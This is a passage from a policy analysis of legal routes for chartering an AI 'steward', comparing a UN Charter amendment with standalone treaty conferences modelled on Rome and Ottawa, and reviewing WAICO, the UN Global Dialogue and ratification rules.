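| 17 December 1963 | Security Council from 11 to 15 members, votes needed from 7 to 9; Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 members | 31 August 1965 | 623 | United States |
| 20 December 1965 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference from 7 to 9 | 12 June 1968 | 905 | Botswana |
| 20 December 1971 | Economic and Social Council from 27 to 54 members | 24 September 1973 | 644 | United States |

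The 1965 amendment fixed an inconsistency left by the first, which had raised the number of votes needed for a Security Council decision from seven to nine but left the old figure in Article 109. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations* (1965) changed the word "seven" to "nine". This took two and a half years to come into force, longer than either enlargement. The permanent members were not responsible for the whole delay. According to the UN Treaty Collection, France was the last of them to ratify, in October 1967, and it took almost eight more months to reach two-thirds of the membership. An amendment can stall because a great power objects or because many other governments have more urgent business.

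#### Who ratified for China

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary refused to recognise Nationalist China's ratification of the 1963 amendments, saying that only the government in Beijing could act for China. If they were right, the amendments lacked one of the five indispensable ratifications. But Schwelb's *The 1963/1965 Amendments to the Charter of the United Nations* (1966) notes that the Soviet Union never argued that the amendments were not in force. The Soviet Union recalled that Beijing had promised not to object to larger councils even before it got its seat. The Nationalists replied that if any condition of Article 108 had not been met, nobody would regard the amendments as in force. Eight governments raised the same objection to the 1965 amendment. The dispute ended only after the Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in October 1971 and Beijing ratified the 1971 amendment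 in September 1972.

Governments could overlook this because nearly all of them wanted the larger councils or could accept them. Under a steward, any government that disliked one of its orders would have a reason to argue that the charter had never legally taken effect. The steward would have to judge that argument if its makers had trained it to act only within its lawful authority.

Taiwan's status would also cause a new problem. Factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips, but the government in Taipei has no seat at the UN, so it could not vote on an amendment or ratify one. Beijing would ratify for China as the UN understands it, but that would not give a steward's inspectors access to factories that Beijing does not control.

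#### Why larger councils are weak evidence

Almost all amendments to the UN Charter have changed numbers. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* summarizes changes to the size of two councils and the votes needed for certain decisions. No government lost a seat, gave up a veto or took on a duty to obey a new body. Ryan argues that in Security Council reform, it is harder to get powerful states to surrender a privilege than to accept more members. Chartering a steward would require more than either, because it would transfer decisions from every government, including the permanent members, to something that is not a government.

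Members have also failed to make changes that should be easy. In 2005 world leaders resolved to delete the UN Charter's references to "enemy states", meaning the losing side in the Second World War, but the references are still there. The three amendments show that the procedure works and roughly how long ratification takes for routine changes, but not whether five nuclear powers would ratify a transfer of authority.

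### The articles a steward would disturb

An amendment would need a new chapter for the steward and changes to several existing articles:

- Article 2(1) bases the UN on the sovereign equality of its members. The five permanent seats already strain this principle. A steward that runs in data centres in one or two countries would strain it further, because the host could switch it off and the others could not.
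- Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. How much computing power a company in Texas may use for a training run is just such a matter today.
- Article 24 gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, which overlaps with the steward's job of policing weapons bans.
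- Article 25, the duty to carry out the Council's decisions, would need an equivalent for the steward.
- Article 27 requires nine votes for a Council decision and, on matters of substance, allows any permanent member to veto it.

Article 27, which gives the permanent members their veto, would probably cause the most trouble. If the steward had to ask the Council to enforce its orders, each permanent member could veto enforcement against itself and its friends, so the steward could enforce its orders only against other states. If the steward could enforce its orders alone, the permanent members would have to give up a protection they have had since 1945. Pasvolsky's remark about controlling amendments suggests that Washington would have refused in 1945, and no permanent member has since offered to give up its veto.

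Settling disputes would be the easiest of the three duties to fit into the Charter. Article 95 already allows members to take their differences to tribunals other than the International Court of Justice, so two states could submit a dispute over a river to the steward without any amendment.

States have sometimes changed how the UN Charter works in practice without amending its text. Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Security Council has long passed resolutions when one of them abstains. Arsanjani (2019) recounts how the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971, and quotes a memorandum in which UN officials reported the widely held view that it is a de facto modification. Such a practice requires an existing text and years without objection, so it could hardly create a steward. It could later loosen the limits on one, which is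 a reason to write those limits tightly. The Security Council might try to found a steward by resolution, as it founded criminal tribunals under Article 41, but its mandate covers only peace and security, any permanent member could veto the resolution, and a later Council could undo it.

#### Priority over other treaties

Article 103 gives obligations under the UN Charter priority over those under other treaties, as a 1992 case involving Libya shows. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya went to the International Court of Justice, arguing that a 1971 aviation treaty allowed it to try the men itself. Days before the Court ruled, the Security Council ordered Libya to comply. The Court refused to grant Libya interim protection because, on first view, the duty to obey the Council prevailed under Article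 103 over any rights in the aviation treaty.

If the UN Charter established the steward, its orders could likewise take precedence over trade agreements, investment treaties and chip supply deals between governments. If the steward ordered a state to send processors to one country and a trade agreement required the state to send them to another, the state would have to follow the order.

Article 103 gives the UN Charter priority only over other agreements. If the steward and the Security Council gave a state contradictory orders, the article would not determine which order prevailed, because both bodies would draw their authority from the Charter. The drafters would have to specify whose orders come first, and the permanent members would presumably insist on the Council's.

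#### Getting rid of the steward

Article 108 also applies to repeal. A single permanent member that had benefited from the steward's decisions could keep it in office by refusing to ratify the repeal, even if the other 192 states wanted to remove it.

The amendment could make the steward's authority lapse after ten years unless the General Assembly renewed it, or let a majority of member states suspend it at any time. States would have to agree on these terms before ratifying, while they could still refuse.

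### The review conference

Governments could also propose a steward at a review conference, a general meeting of all members to reconsider the UN Charter as a whole. Article 109 allows a conference to be called if two-thirds of the General Assembly's members and any nine of the fifteen Security Council members vote for it (reproduced in full in Bellion-Jourdan, 2026, *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*). No permanent member has a veto at this stage. Even if all five were opposed, they could block the conference in the Council only if two other members also withheld their votes.

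Each state has one vote at the conference, which can recommend changes by a two-thirds majority. The changes take effect only when two-thirds of all UN members have ratified them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. Each permanent member can therefore veto a change by not ratifying it, even if it was outvoted at the conference.

#### The conference that never met

At San Francisco, smaller states disliked the veto but accepted it partly because they expected to revisit it soon. The American delegate Harold Stassen did not want to set a date for a review conference because he thought the states pressing for one were those that found the UN Charter inadequate. As a compromise, the third paragraph of Article 109 provided that if no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda.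 At that session, a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven Security Council members would be enough to call the conference.

In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference to review the Charter "at an appropriate time". Bellion-Jourdan calls this wording a diplomatic way to reflect the lack of agreement to go ahead. The Council agreed to the conference in December, with the Soviet Union voting against. The Assembly set up a committee to propose a date and place for the conference, which was to be held under "auspicious international circumstances". Each time the committee reported, the Assembly voted that the time was still not right, until the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s. Schwelb recalls that the jurist Émile Giraud had correctly judged the prospects in a 1955 article on the value of studying a Charter revision that would probably not take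 place.

Soviet opposition could not stop the decision to hold a conference, but the decision set no date. A similar vote to hold a conference at "an appropriate time" would achieve little for supporters of a steward.

#### The campaign to call one now

The Article 109 Coalition, a network of civil society groups, began in Nairobi in May 2024 under another name and has campaigned as Article 109 since September 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA*. Under its roadmap, the General Assembly would pass a resolution in 2027 for a review conference, which would start in 2030 after two to three years of preparation. The campaign lists the "uncontained growth of artificial intelligence" among its reasons for a review, along with nuclear war and inequality. It wants the UN Charter to help governments manage that danger and has not suggested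 giving an AI authority over them.

Interest in a conference to review the Charter under Article 109 has grown in 2026. In June the Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, asked for such a conference, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). The political scientist Justin Haner, in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter* (2026), reports that Romania urged states in the General Assembly to invoke Article 109 and that India raised the review mandate in the Security Council. Germany called the initiative interesting, and Kyrgyzstan's president told his diplomats to start considering amendments. Kazakhstan and The Gambia had already endorsed a conference in 2025, and Brazil, India and South Africa had jointly urged one in 2024. In September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the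 General Assembly that the UN Charter "should also be reviewed".

These are serious governments, but there are only a handful of them, and the Assembly would need 129. Haner also mentions 148 countries that called for UN reform, which is a much vaguer wish. Most of the campaign's supporters want a fairer Security Council and limits on the veto. A steward would be an awkward addition to that agenda. Permanent members might offer to accept one in return for keeping the veto, and other countries might refuse to discuss one until they had permanent seats. Ryan notes that negotiations on Security Council reform alone have continued since 2009 without agreement on a package.

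The two leading states show no interest in amending the Charter either. Bellion-Jourdan describes American pressure on the UN's finances and American withdrawals from international bodies. He presents China as far more supportive, citing a debate it convened in the Security Council in May 2026 on upholding the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. This support may hinder reform, because a government that praises the "original mission" of a text that gives it a veto has little reason to rewrite it.

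The Coalition answers that a permanent member will face greater consequences for blocking a change if most of the world's governments have publicly agreed on it after years of consultation. Ryan accepts that no procedural device can remove the veto, and bases the case for a conference on what it could do without ratifications, such as adopting declarations or agreeing on how to interpret existing articles. Both arguments work better for reforms that many states already want than for a steward. A declaration could set out principles for a steward's charter, for example that people must be able to suspend the steward, but it could not give the steward any powers. A government that refused to ratify the amendment could also present itself as the defender of human self-rule.

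### Clark and Sohn's world authority

The fullest attempt to write a world authority into the UN Charter is *World Peace Through World Law*, published in 1958 by the New York lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn. They revised the Charter article by article. Under their version, every country would disarm completely, in stages and under inspection, and the UN would have its own standing police force. An Executive Council chosen by the Assembly would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto. International courts could decide disputes without needing both sides to consent.

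Clark and Sohn gave all this authority to people, through assemblies, inspectors and judges, so their text is not a charter for a steward. It is still useful to anyone drafting one, because they had to solve some of the same problems. They did not think one state, one vote was a fair basis for a body with real power, so they gave populous countries more votes in the Assembly, up to a ceiling. They confined the UN to powers connected with keeping the peace, reserved the rest to governments and peoples, and added a bill of rights to protect individuals from the UN. A steward with authority over computing power, weapons and rivers would have a wider remit than the UN they designed, and would need at least as many limits.

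The proposed revision also faced the obstacle that a steward's supporters would face. It would have abolished the veto, but it could lawfully take effect only if the five states that held a veto ratified it. At the height of the Cold War, this meant persuading Washington and Moscow to disarm and give up their privileges in the same document. The General Assembly never voted on the proposal.

By the third edition, in 1966, the book offered two alternative plans. The new one left the UN Charter largely as it was and proposed a separate treaty to set up a World Disarmament and World Development Organization, which would work alongside the UN. A separate treaty avoided the amendment procedure in Article 108, but the United States and the Soviet Union would still have had to join, since disarmament without them would have been pointless. Under Article 103, members' duties to the new organisation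 would also have ranked below their duties under the UN Charter, unless states amended the Charter too. Neither plan was adopted, so we cannot tell which would have fared better. Still, it is significant that the two people who had worked hardest on rewriting the UN Charter thought it wise to have a second plan.

### A veto for Russia, France and Britain

An amendment needs the consent of the United States and China, as would any steward worth having. It also needs the consent of Russia, France and Britain, which do not lead in AI. Suppose that, in the invented world with 100 units of computing power, these three hold 3 units between them. Any one of them could block a charter that the holders of the other 97 had accepted. Each could also demand concessions in return for its consent. Russia might ask for an end to restrictions on its chip imports, or France for the right to host the steward.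 These five states have a veto because of the outcome of the Second World War, and nobody designing a forum for AI today would choose them.

The best argument for seeking the consent of France, Russia and the United Kingdom is that a Charter amendment would bind all 193 UN members and take precedence over their other agreements, which no other route can achieve. The amendment would need ratification by 129 members, including these three, the United States and China. A standalone charter that left out France would be easier to conclude, but it would not bind any government that chose not to join.

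Whether this bargain is worthwhile depends on what the steward would do. It seems clearly worthwhile for the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Russia inherited the laboratories of a huge secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and every other government would notice if the steward could not inspect them. The bargain is poor for computing power, because nearly all of the steward's work would take place in countries that would have to agree anyway. Universality would add only a little capacity, and one refusal could block the whole amendment. The three vetoes make no sense for river disputes.

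Reformers cannot repair this by amending Article 108 first. That amendment would itself need all five ratifications.

### How the route does on the three tests

Amending the Charter is slow. The first enlargement took 623 days from adoption to entry into force, but almost nine years from 1956, when members first took up the question. The High Seas Treaty took about as long. If a mandate for a steward came in January 2027 and events moved at that pace, the amendment would take effect around the end of 2035. The Coalition's timetable is a little quicker. If its conference met in 2030 and adopted a text by the end of that year, ratification at the pace of past amendments would finish between September 2032 and June 2033. Both timetables end years after the shorter forecasts for superhuman AI, and no past amendment was as contentious as the one that 129 parliaments and governments would have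 to ratify.

Amending the Charter would probably be more inclusive than either alternative. Every member can propose wording and vote, and the result applies to all of them. But the permanent five would have the most influence over the drafting, because the amendment would need all five to ratify it. The other members would have equal votes regardless of population, and Taiwan would have no say.

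Amending the UN Charter would give the steward the strongest legal power available to bind states. Its orders could carry the same force as the Security Council's and prevail over other treaties. A state that objected could escape them only by leaving the UN, and its right to leave rests on an understanding that nobody has tested. The United States and China can each veto an amendment, so the steward's charter could not take effect without these two states, whose absence would leave it with little practical force. But a refusal by either would also block the charter entirely, because Article 108 does not let a smaller group of willing states go ahead alone.

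## A standalone treaty conference on the model of Rome or Ottawa

States that cannot get a UN Charter amendment past the Security Council's permanent members can write a new treaty without them. The General Assembly can call a treaty conference by a vote that no state can veto. The United States and China could not block the steward's charter by voting against it at any stage, unless the drafters had made their ratification a condition for it to take effect. It would not bind them unless they joined.

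Governments wrote two treaties at standalone conferences in the late 1990s. They wrote the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, at a UN conference open to every state, and voted when consensus failed. They wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in the Ottawa process, a series of meetings for governments that already wanted a ban and had given up on the UN's disarmament talks. American negotiators asked for exceptions at the final session of each and did not get them.

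### Rome

In 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study a permanent criminal court, but the Cold War stopped the work. Trinidad and Tobago revived the idea in 1989 because it wanted a court to try drug traffickers. The Commission finished a draft in 1994, and in December 1995 the Assembly set up a committee to turn it into a text for a conference. The committee's version had 116 articles and about 1,400 passages in square brackets, which marked wording that delegates had not agreed on.

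Delegates from 160 states met in Rome on 15 June 1998 and had five weeks to negotiate. The rules required them to seek general agreement and, failing that, to decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. About sixty "like-minded" states, including Canada and Germany, wanted a prosecutor who could open cases without the Security Council's approval. The biggest disputes were still unresolved in the last week, so the Canadian chairman, Philippe Kirsch, and his colleagues wrote a compromise and circulated it on the final day, to be accepted or rejected as a whole.

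The United States proposed an amendment to bar the court from trying a non-party's citizens for official acts unless their government agreed. Norway moved that the conference take no action on the amendment, and delegates supported Norway by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The United States then asked for a vote on the whole statute, which passed by 120 to 7, with 21 abstentions. The conference did not record votes by name, but China, Israel and the United States said they had voted against. China, like the United States, objected to the court's reach over citizens of non-parties. It also objected to the prosecutor's power to start investigations alone.

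The delegates at Rome made substantial concessions to the great powers. The Security Council can suspend an investigation for a year at a time, and a joining state could keep its citizens out of war crimes cases for seven years. France, which wanted the seven-year clause and later used it, joined the court. The United States obtained many changes to the text but still voted against it. Negotiators of a charter could likewise weaken the steward's powers to please Washington or Beijing and still fail to win their support.

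Sixty states had ratified by April 2002, and the statute entered into force on 1 July. The first judges took office in March 2003, and the court gave its first verdict in March 2012. By January 2025 it had 125 members.

The Rome Statute does not bind states that have not joined it, but the International Criminal Court can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. A charter could copy this. If Malaysia ratified, for example, the steward's rules on computing power could apply to every data centre in Malaysia, including those that American companies own. The owners could then build their next data centre in a country that has not ratified.

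The court has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests, and in two recent cases governments did what suited them at the time. The court's judges issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023, but Mongolia, a member, let him leave after he visited in September 2024. The Philippines arrested its former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and flew him to The Hague, six years after the country had left the court.

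#### What the United States did next

President Bill Clinton signed the statute on 31 December 2000, the last day for signing, but said it had significant flaws and he would not ask the Senate to approve it yet. On 6 May 2002 George W. Bush's administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to join and had no legal obligations from its signature. The letter was meant to end a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That August, Congress authorised the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans held by the court. Washington also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise never to hand over Americans to the court, and cut military aid to some that refused.

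American hostility to the court eased when the court was useful to Washington. The United States abstained in 2005 when the Security Council referred Darfur, in Sudan, to the court, and voted for the referral of Libya in 2011. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered officials to share evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine with the court. Someone arguing that a court founded without the United States can later win its support could cite these years.

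The later record is much worse. Donald Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor in 2020, and Joe Biden lifted them. Trump authorised new ones in February 2025, after the judges had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year they covered eight judges, the prosecutor and his two deputies, and the campaign continued in 2026. American companies may not serve people on the list. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, says he lost his accounts with firms such as Amazon and Airbnb and had trouble with banks in Europe. German newspapers reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source product.

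A court can switch to other office software, but a steward that ran on American chips or in American-owned data centres would have no comparable alternative. The US government could shut it down with the same legal tools.

### Ottawa

In the early 1990s governments negotiated over landmines in forums that worked by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva cannot take up a subject if any member objects. A review of the UN's 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons ended in May 1996 with tighter rules on mines but no ban. By then the Red Cross and a network of charities, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, had been pressing for a ban for four years.

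Canada invited the governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa in October 1996. Fifty took part, and others came as observers. When the meeting closed on 5 October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to come back by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. He had no mandate from the UN or from the meeting. Austria wrote a draft, and governments worked on it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiation in Oslo in September 1997.

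Only governments that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a total ban could participate fully in Oslo. Others could observe but not vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States endorsed the declaration late and then asked for several changes, including a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea, where mines guard the border with the North. The conference would not agree. Clinton announced on 17 September that the United States would not sign, and delegates adopted the treaty the next day. That December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999. China and Russia have never joined.

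Choosing participants at Oslo by their commitment to a ban kept out governments that would have weakened it. The same method could do harm in writing a charter, because the governments that doubted a steward would be the most likely to insist on an off switch, a time limit and demanding tests. If only enthusiasts wrote the charter, the steward might well end up with too much power. An open conference like Rome's is slower and messier, but it lets sceptics take part in the drafting.

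#### Did the ban change countries outside it?

More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. Around a dozen still do or reserve the right to, and the legal trade has almost disappeared. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines left, while outside estimates had once put its stock at 110 million. The United States has used only one since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it stopped making them in 1997.

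This is the best evidence that a treaty can affect states that refuse to sign it, though the treaty was not the only cause. Congress stopped American exports of mines in 1992, four years before Axworthy's speech, and armies were losing interest in a weapon that endangers their own soldiers. American policy has since changed with the president. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea in 2014, Trump cancelled the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since its 2022 invasion, so any stigma has evidently not deterred it.

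The war also led five members that border Russia or its ally Belarus to withdraw from the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The treaty does not allow a state at war to leave until the fighting ends, so Ukraine, which had joined in 2005, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead. Several other members disputed its right to do so.

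These governments had kept the ban for years, and Finland had destroyed about a million mines. They left because a neighbour outside the treaty had the weapon and looked ready to use it. A charter without the leading states would put its members in a similar position. Their companies would have to ask the steward for chips, while companies in neighbouring or competing countries outside the charter would not, and the gap between the countries would grow every month.

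### A ban that no nuclear state joined

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came out of a UN conference, as in Rome, and most of the governments taking part wanted a ban, as in Ottawa. In August 2016 a UN working group in Geneva, which could discuss nuclear disarmament but not negotiate a treaty, voted 68 to 22 to recommend a conference. The General Assembly agreed in December. Delegates adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

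None of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part, and none has joined. The United States, Britain and France said on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend ever to join. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Supporters answer that stigma takes decades to develop, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Eight years is a short time to judge a taboo, but most forecasters now expect superhuman AI to arrive in less time than that.

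The three treaties moved at quite different speeds. In the table, Rome's timeline starts with the Assembly's December 1995 decision to prepare a text for a conference, Ottawa's with Axworthy's invitation, and the nuclear ban's with the Assembly's decision to hold negotiations.

| Treaty | Start to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute | 2 years 7 months | 3 years 11½ months | 6 years 6½ months |
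| Mine Ban Treaty | 11½ months | 1 year 5½ months | 2 years 5 months |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 6½ months | 3 years 6½ months | 4 years 1 month |

Drafting a ban is quicker than setting up an institution, which needs judges, voting rules, a budget and limits on its powers. A charter would be closer to the Rome Statute than to either ban treaty.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China and its partners are setting up an AI organisation without the United States. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN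 Charter, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

Eight more states joined soon after the ceremony. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Vietnam, Iran and Serbia. A Chinese research centre cited there estimates that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their populations come to about 40 per cent of the world total. By November the membership had reached 38.

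Members still have to ratify the agreement. China's legislature voted to do so on 6 November 2026, according to a round-up of that day's votes in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to ratify, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report on a foreign ministry briefing. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Казаков, 2026, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification.

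Three ratifications are enough to start the organisation, so China and Russia need only one partner. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) considers this a problem because nobody knows when the remaining signatories will ratify. A Council of all the members makes the decisions, with a quorum of two-thirds. It must try to reach consensus before it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 of the original 29 could carry a decision, but the exact figure is 14, since the quorum would be 20. If the organisation had only three members, two would be a quorum and could together make any decision.

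A low threshold does little harm when a body cannot give its members orders. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will put no "unnecessary" limits on its members' AI development. Its three priorities are to provide training and technology to developing countries, match those who need AI with those who can supply it, and support the UN's work. It has a secretariat to carry out the Council's decisions, but no published account mentions inspectors, penalties or a power to allocate chips.

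Outside observers disagree about whether the World AI Cooperation Organization will matter. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from a Slovak institute of Asian studies, Veronika Blablová says little is known about its funding and calls it mostly a container for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread through Chinese models more than through documents. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 is more worried, because he thinks institutions that train officials and set technical standards gradually shape what everyone accepts as good practice, even if nobody obeys them.

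*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 discussion in which unnamed researchers and officials dismissed WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They were right that no major Western government had signed, but wrong that few African states had, since ten of the first 29 members are African.

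WAICO is far from a charter for a steward, and its members would need a new agreement before they could give a machine authority over themselves. China says AI must stay under human control, which Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out means control by Communist Party bodies in practice. But WAICO shows that a leading state can bring dozens of governments into a new AI treaty within a year when the treaty requires very little of them. Kazakhstan signed it three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, which rests on a nonbinding declaration. Governments could not belong to both so easily if either had the power to direct its members.

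### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN already has a forum on AI that includes everyone, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it by resolution in 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international meeting on AI in which all 193 member states took part together with companies, academics and civil society.

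The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its four themes were the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries that have it and those that do not, safety, and human oversight. Six months of consultations before the meeting brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, which is a difficulty for anyone hoping to use the Dialogue for a charter. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

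The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A panel of forty experts reports to the Dialogue and has a three-year term. But its chairs have declined to recommend policies because they say this would politicise its evidence.

Still, the nuclear ban began with a working group that had no power to negotiate either. Governments that wanted a charter could use the New York session to find supporters, then ask the Assembly for a conference with the power to negotiate. The participants Tanner and colleagues quote doubted that the Assembly would produce much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on particular issues, such as what to do when an open model causes an incident. They thought American involvement would improve the odds of success in any forum.

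### Could stigma and markets bind the leaders later?

Supporters of this route argue that the leading states don't have to join at the start. They expect willing states to write the treaty, the public to come to see the conduct it forbids as shameful, companies that engage in it to lose customers and investors, and powerful states to eventually comply without signing. The American record on landmines more or less fits this pattern, and the years when the United States helped the International Criminal Court fit it in part.

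Stigma worked against mines under conditions that would not hold for AI. Mines cost a few dollars each, no large industry depended on them, and a modern army could fight without them. Their victims were civilians, often children, and television could show them. Generals could give up mines one regiment at a time, and every mine left unused was a gain even if their government never signed a treaty. Nuclear weapons matter far more to the states that have them, and stigma has led to almost no change in how those states behave.

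Frontier AI looks much more like the nuclear case. In a separate analysis of why AI cooperation has stalled, Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting its confidential models and training. It also finds that middle powers care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it. That is a poor basis for a boycott, because charter members that refused to buy from companies that ignored the steward would cut their own hospitals and firms off from the best models, while those companies went on selling at home.

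At present, the United States has more leverage over the governments that buy its models than they have over it. Görgen reports that an American executive order in June 2026 pulled a frontier model from the world market, and Tanner and colleagues say that many Pax Silica partners soon asked Washington for reassurance about access. A threat from those governments to stop buying would have little force.

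A disaster could change this. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing costs governments more than cooperating. If an AI that nobody had authorised killed thousands of people, training one in secret might become as shameful as using nerve gas, and the leaders could join a treaty that other states had already written. This is a good argument for having a text ready, but a text would not help if nobody survived the crisis or if it left a single company or government in control.

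### What a steward would need on its first day

A ban can work slowly and in part, since a country that halves its use of mines reduces the harm and needs no one else's permission or equipment to do so. A steward has to be a functioning superintelligence, with hardware to run on and governments that carry out its orders. Stigma might one day persuade the United States to accept those orders, but twenty years would probably be too long to wait before issuing them.

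The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. If every country except these two ratified a charter, its steward could allocate roughly a tenth of that power.

| Who ratifies | Most that the steward could allocate |
|---|---|
| Every state except the United States and China | about 10% |
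| Every state except the United States | about 25% |
| Every state except China | about 85% |

These are upper limits, and the first is surely too high. Much of the remaining tenth runs on chips designed in the United States, whose government could stop the supply of replacements.

The members would also need a superintelligence. They might start from a Chinese model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify the numbers that make up the trained system. One such model is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House reports that it ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two American systems. But Chatham House also cites the *Financial Times* on talks between Chinese agencies and companies over whether foreigners should still be allowed to download such weights. If Beijing banned these downloads, the members could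 keep the copies they had but would get no new ones.

A steward built this way would probably be weaker than the systems it was supposed to watch. An American or Chinese laboratory with a more capable AI could hide a training run from the steward, find gaps in its charter, or break into its computers. Even governments that had ratified the treaty might stop obeying the steward if they saw it being outwitted.

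Some duties would suffer less from missing ratifications. Two states could bring a river dispute to the steward even if the United States had not ratified, provided that both had promised to accept the ruling and both trusted the steward. Inspecting laboratories for biological weapons is an intermediate case, because the steward could do useful work in 150 countries but would still miss the ones that people worry about most. Drafters who wanted to use a standalone treaty could therefore leave computing power out of the first version, though the steward would then have some authority over river disputes and biological weapons but none over AI development.

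### Fast, open and weak where it matters

A standalone treaty would probably be quicker than amending the UN Charter. If governments began in January 2027, a charter would enter into force in June 2029 at the pace of the Ottawa landmine treaty, in February 2031 at the pace of the nuclear ban treaty, or in July 2033 at the pace of the Rome Statute. Even June 2029 would be too late if AI surpasses top experts before 2028, which some people think may well happen. WAICO could start within eighteen months of being proposed, but only because its members agreed to so little.

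How inclusive this route is depends on the model. A Rome conference lets every government draft, propose changes and vote, though a small group around the chairman may write the decisive text in the last days. An Ottawa process gives drafting power to those who already agree. Under either model, a government can refuse to be bound, a right it would lose under an amendment to the UN Charter. Citizens who want no part of a steward would therefore have more protection on this route than on the UN route, at least if their government listened to them.

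The treaty would bind its members, although their duties under the UN Charter would take precedence. It would not bind the United States or China unless they joined, and together they hold about nine-tenths of the computing power a steward would need. Past American behaviour suggests that the United States might tolerate a steward that did not affect its interests, cooperate with one that was useful, and impose sanctions on one that gave orders to American companies.

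## Which states must ratify before a treaty starts

A treaty's entry-into-force clause sets the ratifications required before the treaty takes effect. The drafters of a standalone treaty could use this clause to prevent the treaty from launching a steward without the United States and China. They could require both countries to ratify, or require ratification by states that together hold most of the world's AI chips. The clause largely determines whether a new treaty starts quickly and whether it binds the leading states when it does.

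Leaving out the clause on when a treaty starts is the strictest choice, because under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention the treaty then starts only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, unless those states agree otherwise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban superintelligence rather than charter one, counts several deadlines from its entry into force but has no clause on when that happens. If 150 states negotiated it in that form, any one of them could delay it for the rest by not ratifying.

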